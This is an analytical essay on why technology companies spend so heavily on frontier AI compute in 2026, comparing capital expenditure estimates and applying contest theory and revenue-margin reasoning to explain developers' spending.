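# Race incentives and the demand for frontier AI training

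## Who pays for frontier AI and what counts as a return

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Training and running these models takes compute, a term for either the chips, data centres and electricity used or the amount of calculation they perform. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, expect their capital expenditure, which is money spent on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips, to total more than $720 billion in 2026, nearly three times the 2024 level (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*). Why the companies spend so much is disputed. This matters because the reason determines whether cheaper or more efficient chips would lower the total bill or only lead the companies to buy more computing.

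### The spenders

Frontier developers choose how large a model to train, but many of them do not own the machines. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their compute from cloud companies, which build the data centres. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, and Meta trains its own models, so in those cases the developer and the owner of the chips are one firm. Adding cloud companies' capital expenditure to developers' costs can count the same machines twice. If Anthropic rents chips from Amazon, for example, the chips count towards Amazon's capital expenditure and the rent counts towards Anthropic's costs.

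Lenders have become more important as the cloud companies run short of cash. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, put the combined free cash flow (operating cash left after capital expenditure) of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft at about $62 billion for the year to September 2026, down 70% from a year before. S&P Global Ratings (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027*, expects free cash flow to be negative in 2026 and 2027 for each of the six largest spenders, those four plus Oracle and SpaceX, with no recovery before 2029. Debt, share sales, leases and guarantees fill the gap. Gibson (2026), in *Big Tech debt-driven AI race tests investor confindence*, reported that Oracle alone raised $43 billion of debt in its 2026 fiscal year. Lenders collect only interest and principal, however valuable AI turns out to be, so they have less reason than shareholders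 to finance a project with a small chance of a very large return.

Governments also buy compute. In *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion*, a release from the market researcher IDC, Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez (2026) listed publicly funded national AI programmes among the newer buyers of servers. They judged these programmes' spending to be less exposed to commercial budget cycles than companies' spending.

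### Three uses of compute

A training run is the computation that produces one model. It includes initial training on large amounts of text and other data, and later reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring procedure rewards the better attempts. Researchers measure a run's size in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic operations.

Experiments are smaller runs in which researchers test a method or data set before using it in a large run. Most never become products. Experiments and training runs together make up research compute.

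Inference means running a trained model to answer users. A training run ends, but inference costs continue for as long as people use the model, and they grow with the number of users and the length of the answers.

The same chips can usually be used for model development, inference or rental, so a company's purchases do not reveal which use it had in mind. *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* (St. Amant, Parayil and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft paper, describes these uses as competing for a limited supply of chips within a cloud company, with the earning power of each dollar as the obvious test. Alphabet's managers instead said in July 2026 that frontier model development came first, followed by the main products and cloud customers, according to Statementdog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, an earnings call transcript with a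 Chinese summary.

### How large the spending is

The widest recent estimate, from the market researcher TrendForce, covers nine cloud companies: Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. On October 14, 2026, TrendForce put their combined capital expenditure at $957 billion for 2026, 106% more than in 2025, and at more than $1.5 trillion for 2027, as EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) reported.

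The four largest American companies publish guidance for investors, and Fitzgerald has tracked it through the year. His January figure for Microsoft is an estimate.

| Capital expenditure for 2026, $ billion | January guidance | July guidance | October guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more | 175 | 170 |
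| Total | 640 or more | 720–745 | 720–740 |

Subtracting the October total from TrendForce's $957 billion leaves between $217 billion and $237 billion for Oracle and the four Chinese companies, which looks high. Evertiq's *AI server shipments forecast raised to 31% YoY in 2026* (2026) reports that TrendForce's nine-company total in August was $886.7 billion, with nearly 90% of it from the five North American firms. If the same split applied in October, the Chinese companies would account for roughly $100 billion of the $957 billion, and Oracle would have to spend well over $100 billion in a single year. TrendForce also raised its 2026 estimate by $70 billion between August and October, while the guidance of the four largest companies hardly changed.

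Different definitions may explain part of the gap between the estimates. *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (EconoTimes, 2026) noted that a July estimate from the data company FactSet, near $800 billion for the large cloud companies, included finance leases and customer prepayments. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gave a figure of up to $828 billion for five technology companies. The $957 billion figure is best read as the top of the plausible range.

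The companies have so far given investors only qualitative guidance for 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four will likely spend a trillion dollars. If they keep their present share of TrendForce's nine-company total, they would account for about $1.15 trillion of the forecast $1.5 trillion, which is somewhat more than Fitzgerald's figure. S&P Global Ratings projects over $1.3 trillion for its own group of six companies.

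### Why capital expenditure is not training demand

These totals are a poor measure of demand for training larger models, partly because they cover more than AI. Amazon's $220 billion also pays for robots and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*), and in the third quarter its cloud unit accounted for $51 billion of the company's $79 billion in spending. St. Amant and colleagues cite an estimate that about 75% of the large cloud companies' 2026 spending goes to AI infrastructure. Applied to the October guidance, that share would put the four companies' AI spending at around $550 billion for all uses, including inference.

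A second difficulty is price. TrendForce raised its growth forecast for 2027 from 50% to 60% because servers cost more, suppliers are quoting higher prices for scarce components, and they want payment in advance, none of which increases the number of chips. TrendForce expects AI server shipments to grow by almost 36% in 2027 and their value by more than 90%, which implies that the average price will rise by about 40%. IDC recorded a similar pattern in the second quarter of 2026, when the average server with graphics processors (GPUs, the most common AI chips) cost 43.6% more than a year earlier and manufacturers shipped 10.8% fewer of them. Computing capacity may not have fallen, since newer servers can do more computation and revenue from servers with other kinds of AI chips more than tripled.

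Memory chips are the main cause of the higher prices. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory will account for 47% of cloud companies' capital expenditure in 2026 and 68% in 2027. A rising share is credible, but the 2027 figure is hard to accept. At the time, TrendForce expected these companies to spend $1.3 trillion in 2027, and 68% of that is about $880 billion. Its October forecast for all servers worldwide in 2027, including their memory, is only a little over $1 trillion. Alphabet said that servers and networking equipment together made up about 65% of its technical investment in the third quarter of 2026, and buildings made up the rest.

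Capital expenditure figures also exclude some compute. Meta counts the capacity it rents from other cloud companies as an operating expense. It has agreed to fund 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas, and to lease the sites from 2028 and 2029. Most of the construction spending will therefore appear in other investors' accounts.

Companies commit to spending so far ahead that the figures would keep rising for some time even if a developer stopped enlarging its training runs tomorrow. Alphabet expects its servers to last six years and its data centres between seven and 40, so a purchase made in 2026 will serve models that nobody has designed yet. Its commitments extend even further ahead. At the end of September it had promised future purchases of $924 billion, several times its capital expenditure for the year.

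### Three kinds of return

People who call the spending reckless, or sensible, often have different returns in mind.

**Capability per dollar** is the improvement in what a model can do for each extra dollar of compute. It is a technical measure that doesn't depend on customers. It can fall steeply even as capability keeps rising. For example, if each equal step up in ability needed ten times the compute of the last, it would cost ten times as much. Spending regardless of this return would mean continuing to enlarge training runs after each enlargement brought only negligible improvement.

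**Margin on a model** treats one model as an investment. If a model earns revenue *R* over its life, costs *V* to serve to users and costs *T* to train, the developer makes *R − V − T*. With revenue of $3 billion, serving costs of $1 billion and training costs of $1 billion, the developer makes $1 billion. By this measure, a developer spends regardless of returns if it starts a training run expecting that the model will never recover its cost. An early loss does not prove that the developer expected this. Meta told investors in October that its AI model Muse is very compute-intensive to run, but that it expects to improve the model's cost efficiency more than tenfold within a year and to make a profit once revenue reaches scale.

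**Profit after paying for the next model** is the return to an investor in the whole company. While the model in the example is on sale, its developer is training a successor. If the successor costs $4 billion, the company takes in $3 billion, spends $1 billion on serving and $4 billion on training, and ends the period $2 billion short, even though the model on sale is a success. The shortfall can recur for years if each model costs several times as much as the last, and it can end quickly once training costs level off. A developer that disregarded this return would keep raising its training spending without expecting later profits ever to cover the accumulated losses.

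The test in each case is what the developer expected when it committed the money, because a reasonable bet may fail and a company may make a profit it never sought.

Cloud companies apply their own standard. St. Amant and colleagues define capital efficiency as saleable output per dollar spent, and argue that the return on invested capital has to improve faster than the cost of raising that capital. They add that the price of a given level of AI ability keeps falling, so a provider has to cut its costs at least as fast to maintain its current return. A cloud company can meet this standard while its tenants lose money, as long as they keep paying rent.

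### Cheaper chips and the rebound

The rebound is the extra use of a resource that follows when it becomes cheaper or more efficient. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year on compute, and chips become twice as efficient for the same price. It can do the same work for $5 billion, or spend the same $10 billion and do twice as much. It might even spend $20 billion and do four times as much. Economists describe this response with the price elasticity of demand, written *ε*, which is roughly the percentage rise in purchases when the price falls by 1%. If *ε* is constant and the price of computing halves, the new bill is 2^(*ε*−1) times the old one: half as large when *ε* is 0, unchanged when *ε* is 1 and double when *ε* is 2. The same choice can arise without new chips. St. Amant and colleagues sorted users' requests by length, sent each group to separate machines, and needed about half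 as many GPUs for the same set of requests. Microsoft could keep a saving of that kind or fill the freed machines with more work. A company with a fixed amount of work to do would keep the saving. One that can sell more output at a profit would buy more compute, and so might one that has to match its rivals, since in some models of a contest total spending depends on the value of the prize and not on the price of compute.

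Prices have recently risen. TrendForce thinks that cloud companies may respond to higher memory prices by raising their budgets to maintain their purchases of AI chips, or by putting less memory in each system. The first response would suggest that demand is not very sensitive to price (an *ε* below 1), in which case a later fall in prices would reduce total spending. But demand for AI is also growing, which can raise budgets even if buyers are sensitive to price, so rising budgets in 2026 do not show that *ε* is below 1.

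### Three explanations and a way to tell them apart

One explanation for the spending is rivalry. Each developer spends because the others do, and because falling behind would hurt it more than buying the chips. Another is that developers and cloud companies expect an ordinary profit, with customers paying enough to cover the investment, as in any growing industry. The third is a bet on transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy as much as the industrial revolution did. Someone who takes that prospect seriously may accept years of losses for a modest chance of an enormous gain. A company can have all three motives, and its executives have reasons to stress whichever one their audience prefers.

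The motives predict different behaviour when a rival cuts back. Suppose one developer spends less for a reason specific to it, such as failed financing or a late chip delivery, and nothing else changes. If the others are driven by rivalry, they should spend less too, because they face less pressure. If they want ordinary profit, they should spend as much as before or more, because the rival's customers are now available. If they are betting on transformative AI, they should hardly react unless they believe that only the first developer to build it will gain. The cutback has not changed when transformative AI will arrive or what it will be worth.

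Few cases cleanly test how one company's spending cut affects other companies' spending, because bad news about AI usually reaches them all at once. One small case came in October 2026, when Microsoft lowered its planned spending for the year from $175 billion to $170 billion because outside suppliers had delivered capacity late. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply. This kind of cut suits the test, but $5 billion is too little to have a visible effect on other companies' budgets.

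## The case that rivalry sets the spending

In July 2024 Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Alphabet, told investors that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in the same week that many companies might be building too much. But he called their decisions rational, because a company that fell behind would be "out of position" in the most important technology of the next 10 to 15 years, NBC DFW reported. By September 2025 he was saying that misspending "a couple hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate but that building too slowly was the greater danger, according to Lazarus (2025), in *It's not just Sam Altman warning about an AI bubble*. David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, took the 2024 remarks as confirmation that game theory and the fear of missing out drive the spending, rather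 than revenue or usage.

The remarks don't establish that much. Suppose a company is unsure how much computing capacity it will need. It loses $1 for each dollar of unused capacity and forgoes $4 of profit for each dollar of capacity it lacks. Its best plan is to build until it has an 80% chance of having enough, since 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, so it will usually overbuild. It would do this even with no competitors. Zuckerberg's example, that superintelligence might arrive in three years when Meta had planned for five, describes a risk about the timing of the technology. Pichai added that surplus infrastructure would be useful elsewhere in Alphabet, which makes overbuilding cheaper.

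Rivalry matters if how much a company loses by building too little depends on how much other companies have built. Economists model this situation as a contest, a competition in which no one can recover the effort they spend, whether or not they win.

### The all-pay auction

In an all-pay auction the highest bidder takes the prize and every bidder pays their bid. Training a frontier model is similar in that the developer of the second-best model doesn't get its money back.

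Suppose two developers bid at the same time for a prize worth *V* to each of them. If one were sure to bid 30 for a prize of 100, the other would bid 31, and the first would then want to bid 32 or save its money. So in equilibrium, where neither developer wants to change its plan, each one's bid has to be uncertain to the other.

Let *G*(*x*) be the probability that the rival bids less than *x*. A bid of *x* then earns *V* · *G*(*x*) − *x* on average. A developer will mix between several bids only if they all earn the same amount, and a bid of zero earns nothing because it loses. Therefore *V* · *G*(*x*) − *x* = 0, which gives *G*(*x*) = *x*/*V*. Each developer's bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and *V* and averages *V*/2, so the two together spend *V* on average and their expected profit is zero. If the prize is $100 billion, for example, a bid of $30 billion wins 30% of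 the time, so its average winnings of $30 billion only cover its cost. Rent dissipation, the share of a prize's value that contestants use up in trying to win it, is therefore 100%.

That is an average, and two bids drawn this way add up to more than *V* half the time, so an industry could spend more than the prize was worth even if no one miscalculated.

With *n* equal bidders, a bid has to beat *n* − 1 others, and the condition becomes *V* · *G*(*x*)^(*n*−1) = *x*. The average bid falls to *V*/*n* and the total stays at *V*. With three or more bidders there are other equilibria, including some in which a bidder stays out. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996) proved in *The all-pay auction with complete information* that expected total spending is *V* and every bidder's expected profit is zero in all of them. If frontier AI worked like this, expected total spending would not change when one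 of a group of equal developers left, as long as two remained.

### The prize for coming second

The runner-up in AI may still have a good business. Suppose there are two developers, and the winner gets 60 and the loser gets 40. Each gets at least 40 even if it spends nothing, so they compete only for the extra 20. Their total expected spending is 20, although the market is worth 100. Spending depends on the prize spread, which is the difference between what the winner and the runner-up receive.

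A third developer can change this greatly. If third place pays nothing, a developer that bids nothing earns nothing. Competition pushes every developer's expected profit down to that level, so three equal developers together spend the full 100. If third place paid 30, each developer would be sure of 30, and together they would spend 40 of the 130 available. A market where the top two companies earn almost the same can therefore still support an expensive race if the third earns very little.

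### Unequal rivals spend less

Now suppose the prize is worth 100 to one developer and 50 to the other, perhaps because the first has more customers who would buy a better model. The weaker developer will never bid more than 50, so the stronger one can secure a profit of 50 by bidding just above 50. It will bid less only if its expected profit is still 50, which requires 100 · *G*(*x*) − *x* = 50, where *G*(*x*) is now the probability that the weaker developer bids at most *x*. At *x* = 0 the equation gives *G* = ½, so the weaker developer stays out half the time. Otherwise its bid is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 50, so its average bid is 12.5, counting the times it stays out as zero. The stronger developer's bids are spread evenly between 0 and 50 and average 25.

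Total expected spending is 37.5 when one developer values the prize at 100 and the other at 50, compared with 100 when both value it at 100. The fall in effort when one contestant is clearly ahead or stronger is called the discouragement effect. It can be strong enough that a more valuable prize reduces spending. If both developers valued the prize at 50, they would spend 50 between them, so doubling its value to one of them lowers the total by a quarter.

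Extra challengers don't necessarily restore competition. Baye and colleagues showed that when one strong bidder faces several equally weak ones, total spending is highest if only one of the weak bidders takes part. But if two developers value the prize at 100, the weaker ones drop out and total spending returns to 100. On this account, heavy spending depends much more on having at least two closely matched leaders than on the number of companies behind them.

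### When money only buys a better chance

A developer can spend more than its rivals and still lose because it chose a worse training method, so an all-pay auction, which the highest spender always wins, is too strict a model for AI. In the contest that the economist Gordon Tullock proposed in 1980, spending works like buying lottery tickets. A developer that spends *x* when total spending is *X* wins with probability *x*/*X*.

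*Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) gives the standard solution. Another dollar raises a developer's chance of winning by (*X* − *x*)/*X*², and the developer keeps spending until that increase times *V* falls to one dollar. With *n* equal rivals, each spends *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*² and the total is *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*. Three rivals together spend two thirds of *V*, and each expects a profit of one ninth of *V*. Two rivals would spend half of *V* and ten would spend 90%, so here each new competitor does raise the total.

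Raising every developer's spending to a power *r* before calculating the shares changes how much luck matters in the model. Equilibrium spending is then *r* times as large, as long as *r* is no greater than *n*/(*n* − 1). With three rivals and an *r* of ½, total spending is a third of *V*. Spending in a Tullock contest therefore depends on how much a developer can improve its odds by outspending its rivals. In AI, *r* would depend on how reliably extra compute produces a better model and on how strongly customers prefer the better model. As *r* becomes very large, the contest turns into an all-pay auction, where only the ranking counts and a developer would pay for a negligible improvement if it decided who came first. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a related model to calculate how much the contest speeds up development, with the strength of the contest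 fitted to an assumed racing speed.

Models of patent races lead to similar results. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) traces the early ones to Loury (1979) and Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), among others. In these models, each firm makes a single investment choice, which links market structure to the speed of research. If a firm's discoveries arrive at random, at a rate proportional to its spending, then its chance of being first is its share of total spending, which is Tullock's formula. In a patent race, spending more also brings the discovery forward, and an impatient firm would pay something for that even without a rival.

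In Lazear and Rosen's 1981 tournament model, each contestant's performance is their effort plus a random amount, and the best performance wins. Two equal contestants raise their effort until its marginal cost equals the gap between the winning and losing prizes, multiplied by the rate at which extra performance improves the odds of winning when the two are level. Effort rises with the prize gap and falls as luck becomes more important. For AI, even a very large prize may therefore produce little spending if winning depends more on an unpredictable research idea than on compute.

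### What happens when compute gets cheaper

Suppose every developer pays the same price *p* for a unit of compute. A developer that buys *q* units spends *b* = *pq*. Since they all pay the same price, the one with the most compute is also the one that has spent the most. Its expected profit in an all-pay auction is

*V* × (probability that *b* is the highest) − *b*.

The price no longer appears, so developers spend the same amount whatever compute costs. Together they spend *V* and buy *V*/*p* units. If the price halves, total spending stays the same and the amount of compute doubles. The Tullock contest gives the same result, because total spending there is a fixed fraction of *V*. In both cases the price elasticity of demand, *ε*, is exactly 1. An algorithmic improvement that all developers share has the same effect as a cheaper chip.

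The developers gain nothing from the lower price, since their expected profits and relative positions don't change. Chip sellers have little reason to offer it, because if buyers will spend a fixed sum at any price, a seller with market power profits most by selling fewer chips at a higher price.

Cloud companies' budgets rose along with memory prices in 2026. In a pure contest with a fixed prize, budgets should have stayed constant, so the rise fits a pure contest only if the prize grew too. However, those budgets also cover a lot of inference, which contest theory doesn't describe.

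The result holds only if all the developers pay the same price. Baye and colleagues point out that a bidder with higher costs behaves like one that values the prize less, so a price cut for one developer can discourage bidding in the same way as a difference in valuations. The table shows an all-pay auction between two developers for a prize of $100.

| Price per unit of compute | Total expected spending | Compute bought |
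|---|---|---|
| $2 for both developers | $100 | 50 units |
| $1 for both developers | $100 | 100 units |
| $1 for one, $2 for the other | $50 | 37.5 units |

When only one developer gets the cheaper chips, the two together spend less and buy less compute than before the price fell. Total spending is *V* multiplied by the ratio of the lower price to the higher one. If two developers had the cheaper chips, spending would return to $100, however many others still paid $2. An efficiency gain that only one developer has can therefore lower total spending until a second developer matches it.

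Developers also have a reason to seek a cost advantage. In *Contests with Investment*, Münster (2006) studied an all-pay auction in which contestants can first invest to reduce their own cost of bidding. A developer that designs its own chips makes this kind of investment, so its design costs should count as part of the cost of the race.

The result also fails if the value of the prize changes. Cheaper compute lowers the cost of serving users, so the winner might earn more, and spending would rise in proportion. But cheaper compute could also help followers reproduce the best model soon after its release, which would make winning less valuable and reduce spending.

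The effect of price on spending also depends on how performance improves with compute. In a Lazear–Rosen tournament, the chance of winning depends on the performance gap between contestants. If each doubling of compute improves performance by the same amount, a given ratio of compute always produces the same gap, and spending is again independent of price. If performance rises faster than this, cheaper compute makes it easier to open a gap too large for luck to close, and total spending increases. If performance levels off, spending falls as compute gets cheaper, because more compute no longer gives anyone much of an advantage.

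### Races with more than one round

Developers release one model after another, and a company that loses one round can win the next. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Harris and Vickers studied races in which firms observe each other's progress and respond to it. In these race models, a firm can overtake the leader, but firms that fall behind can also become discouraged.

In a best-of-three Tullock contest between two equal developers for a prize of 100, for example, the two together spend about 33 in the first round. The winner then needs one more win and the loser needs two, and their combined spending falls to about 19 in the second round. The leader wins that round, and the contest, three times out of four. If the other developer wins it, the third round decides the whole prize, and they spend 50 on it. Total spending averages 64, which is more than the 50 they would spend in a single-round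 contest, but discouragement in the second round keeps it well below 100.

Adding rounds doesn't remove the effect. In *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests*, Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026) proved that two equal players together spend less, on average, than the prize is worth in any contest that can end after a finite number of rounds. In many familiar formats, their spending stays well below the prize's value however long the contest is. One such format is a tug-of-war, which a player wins by getting a set number of wins ahead. As the leader's advantage grows, the other player gives up, even if many rounds remain.

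Deng and colleagues attribute this to what they call exchangeability, meaning that the number of past wins counts but their order doesn't, so an early success never loses its value. Under different rules, spending can come arbitrarily close to the full value of the prize. This can happen if a player needs a long run of consecutive wins, because a single defeat then wipes out the leader's progress. The general condition is that the leader still has a strong reason to try to finish the contest and the other player always has a good chance of reversing the lead.

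The case that rivalry sets AI spending is stronger if a new method can quickly make an old lead worthless. It is weaker if leads accumulate, for example because the best model attracts the most users and their data improves the next model. A lasting lead makes the prize larger, but it also gives trailing companies a reason to stop competing.

### When one developer holds back

All the developers in a contest would gain if they agreed to spend less. Two bidders for a prize of 100 normally expect no profit. If they both agreed to bid 1, each would expect to earn 49, but either could then take the whole prize by bidding 2. Fudenberg and Koh quote two chief executives whose remarks in January 2026 fit this pattern. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer it,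 but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. Their reasons may have had little to do with saving money. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms also risk a disaster that would end all their profits. When that risk is high compared with the profit from going further, a firm wants to stop only if its rival stops too. When the risk is low, it prefers to continue whatever its rival does.

If rivalry drives spending, contest theory shows that a cutback by one developer can lead the others to spend either less or more. In a two-developer all-pay auction for a prize of 100, if one developer's costs double, the other's average spending falls from 50 to 25. But if three equal developers compete for the same prize and one drops out, the remaining two each raise their average spending from about 33 to 50.

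Results are also mixed in the Tullock contest. Three equal rivals for a prize of 100 spend about 22 each. If a failed financing round limits one of them to 10, the other two each raise their spending to about 24, because an extra dollar now buys a larger share of the total. Total spending still falls, from about 67 to 59.

Rivalry is hard to distinguish from an ordinary search for profit, since both can lead companies to spend more when a competitor cuts back. The clearest sign of rivalry would be a leader reducing its spending after its only close competitor had weakened. A company that only wanted the competitor's customers would have no reason to spend less then.

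### What people do in experiments

The theory assumes that contestants calculate correctly and care only about money. In laboratory experiments, people usually spend more than it predicts. Sheremeta's 2013 survey covered 30 studies of Tullock contests between equal players, and overspending was statistically significant in 28 of them. In the median study, spending was 72% above the prediction. With three rivals, that excess would raise total spending from 67% of the prize to about 115%, so the rivals would lose money on average.

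The excess varies with the design of the experiment. In work by Lim and colleagues that the survey describes, spending was 30% above the prediction with two players, 61% with four and 230% with nine. People also spent more when the experimenter gave them more to spend. In one experiment with four players and a prize of 120, theory predicted a bid of 22.5 for everyone. Players who had 60 to spend bid 29.3 on average, while those who had 40 bid 21.0. Sheremeta attributes this pattern largely to mistakes, since a confused player with more money can make larger ones.

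Some people also like winning for its own sake. When Sheremeta offered a prize of zero and still charged players for their bids, more than 40% of the players bid something. Those who bid more when the prize was zero also tended to bid more for real prizes.

The players were individuals competing for small sums from the experimenter, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to companies with boards and lenders. The direction of the effects is better evidence. Sheremeta (2018), in *Experimental Research on Contests*, reports that most predictions about how behaviour changes hold even though people overbid. Total effort rises with the prize and falls when players are unequal or when luck matters more. The exception to overbidding is Lazear and Rosen's tournament, where the 2013 survey found average effort close to the prediction.

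The link between money available and money spent may matter most for AI. In the basic models, cash that contestants have no reason to bid doesn't affect how much they spend. If companies behave at all like the people in these experiments, easier financing could raise spending even when the prize hasn't changed.

### When a rival's progress makes a model obsolete

*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) models rivalry as a continuing loss of value, which suits a business that sells its product every day better than a contest for a single prize does. In the model, customers choose between developers by capability and price. If prices are equal, a developer's market share is its capability, raised to a power *θ*, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all developers. This is a Tullock contest in which the prize is the market and capability takes the place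 of money. When *θ* is 1, three equally capable developers each have a third of the market. If one doubles its capability, the others each fall to a quarter, even though their own models are as good as before.

Zhang and Zhang treat this loss as depreciation. They calculate that a leading model loses value each year at an ordinary rate of wear plus *δ*₁ times the growth rate of the technological frontier, where *δ*₁ = 1 + *θ*(1 − 1/*N*) and *N* is the number of developers. With three developers, a *θ* of 1 and a frontier that advances by 30% a year, the second term alone is 50% a year. A developer that is behind loses value even faster. Their "Red Queen" theorem gives the minimum share of revenue that a leader must invest to keep its position.

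The model gives a precise meaning to the idea that a developer can't stop spending without falling behind, but it is weaker evidence for a race than it first appears. The frontier advances at a fixed rate that no developer influences, so it would keep moving at the same speed even if every developer cut its spending. The theorem also gives the cost of keeping up without showing that keeping up is profitable. The model implies that when a developer's market share is below half, a rival's progress reduces the value of adding to the developer's own capability. This is another form of discouragement, because it gives the developer a reason to invest less. Above half, a rival's progress raises that value, so the leader has more reason to defend its position.

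Zhang and Zhang also describe how cheaper compute can increase the bill even without rivalry between developers. When the price of using a model falls, companies that build applications on it may switch to designs that use far more computation per task, such as agents that reason through many steps. If this pushes the elasticity of demand above 1, total spending on AI services rises. This would make the market more valuable to whichever developer leads it, so the prize would no longer be fixed.

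### Competition can also make investment less profitable

An old objection in economics to the case for rivalry is that competition can discourage investment by reducing the profit from each improvement. A monopolist that improves its model can charge more for it, but two developers that make the same improvement may have to pass most of its value on to customers through lower prices.

Gui and Dai's *Power Couple?* (2026) models AI development and energy supply. In an extension with two developers, each first chooses how capable to make its AI model and then sets a price. Competition divides the market between them and can also make revenue grow more slowly as capability increases. Both effects lower the return to a larger AI model and make the developers more sensitive to the cost of energy.

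The size of the market determines whether this is enough to restrain them. When the market is moderate, at least one developer limits itself to what renewable energy can power. When it is large, both continue to the frontier even if they have to use fossil fuels. In one calibrated example, the change comes at a market potential of $170.5 billion. Gui and Dai call this level plausible because AI investment in the United States reached $285.88 billion in 2025. But what companies invest isn't the same as what customers will pay, so the comparison doesn't show that the market has passed the threshold.

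Their model covers a single period, in which neither developer can gain by arriving first. Such an advantage could make competition increase spending even while reducing profits. Suppose that without much price competition the leader would earn 60 and the runner-up 40. Stronger competition cuts these to 50 and 10, because customers now abandon the weaker model unless it is very cheap. Combined earnings before training costs fall from 100 to 60, but the gap between the leader's and runner-up's earnings doubles from 20 to 40, and in an all-pay auction spending doubles with it. The objection succeeds if competition hurts the leader more than the runner-up. For example, if a rival could copy each advance within weeks, the leader's earnings might fall to 15 while the runner-up still earned 10, reducing the gap to 5.

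## The case that revenue and margins set the spending

In contest models, rivals' spending depends on the prize they hope to win. A simpler view is that a developer forecasts how much its customers will buy, orders enough compute to serve them and train the next model, and expects a profit. On this view, AI differs from other growing industries mainly in how fast demand changes and how early a company has to order compute. Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave a detailed version of this account in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*.

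### Guessing demand in advance

In Amodei's example, which uses invented round numbers, a developer spends $100 billion a year on compute. Half of the compute trains models, and the other half serves customers, who pay $150 billion. The developer's profit is therefore $50 billion.

The developer has to order its compute a year or two ahead, so it commits to the spending before it knows what demand will be. Demand then determines how much compute is left for research. If customers want $90 billion of service, serving them takes $30 billion of compute, research gets the other $70 billion, and the company loses $10 billion. If they want $210 billion, research gets $30 billion and the company makes a profit of $110 billion. Amodei therefore reads a profit as a sign that a developer underestimated demand, and a loss as a sign that it overestimated demand.

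The gross margin, two thirds in this example, is the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers. If research takes a share *s* of compute and the gross margin is *g*, each dollar of compute brings in (1 − *s*)/(1 − *g*) dollars of revenue. The developer covers its compute bill when *s* is smaller than *g*. The example leaves out salaries and all other costs.

### Why research gets a middling share

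Patel asked why a developer that believed in rapid progress wouldn't put much more than half of its compute into research. Amodei's first reason was that the returns are logarithmic. Each doubling of research compute yields roughly the same improvement, so going from $5 billion to $10 billion helps as much as going from $50 billion to $100 billion. Raising research from $50 billion to $70 billion yields only about half the improvement of a doubling, but it uses $20 billion of compute that could have earned $60 billion from customers. That lost revenue turns the $50 billion profit into a $10 billion loss.

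His second reason was that a developer with no revenue couldn't raise money or sign contracts for the next year's compute. But a developer that only served its existing model would fall behind and lose its customers. He concluded that the research share settles somewhere in the middle, and used 50% for illustration.

The best research share depends on how much an improvement is worth, as well as on logarithmic returns. Suppose that 1% more research compute lets a developer earn *a*% more from each dollar of compute it uses to serve customers. With total compute fixed, revenue is proportional to *s*^*a* · (1 − *s*), where *s* is the research share. Revenue is highest when *s* = *a*/(1 + *a*), so the best share is a fifth when *a* is ¼, a half when *a* is 1 and three quarters when *a* is 3. Rivalry can raise *a*. If customers move to whichever model is best, a small improvement brings in a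 lot of revenue, much of it from competitors. A developer may then choose a high research share for ordinary commercial reasons, even though the industry as a whole gains little from it.

### One model and its successor

In Amodei's other example, a model cost $1 billion to train last year. This year it brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, so it earns a $2 billion profit over its life. But the developer also spends $10 billion this year training the next model, so it loses $7 billion for the year.

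After serving costs, this model earns three times what it cost to train. If all of a company's models did that, the company would make money in any year when the next model cost less than three times as much as the current one. Amodei said the industry's compute was growing roughly threefold a year, which is close to that break-even point, but the tenfold step in his example is far beyond it. If the $10 billion model also earned three times its cost and its successor cost another $10 billion, the company would make $20 billion that year and more than recover the earlier loss. That depends on revenue growing in proportion to training cost.

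Amodei expects the increases to slow. He thinks the economy might grow by 10% to 20% a year even with advanced AI, which is too slow for compute to keep tripling. Once the increases slow, developers would spend about the same on each model as on the last and rely on algorithmic progress, meaning methods that reach the same capability with less compute.

### Three or four firms

Amodei forecast that the AI industry would settle at "three, maybe four" firms with moderate profits, like cloud computing. A newcomer would have to risk perhaps $100 billion and match the existing firms' expertise, and its entry would lower the margins that attracted it. He also thinks that AI models differ more than cloud services do, which weakens price competition.

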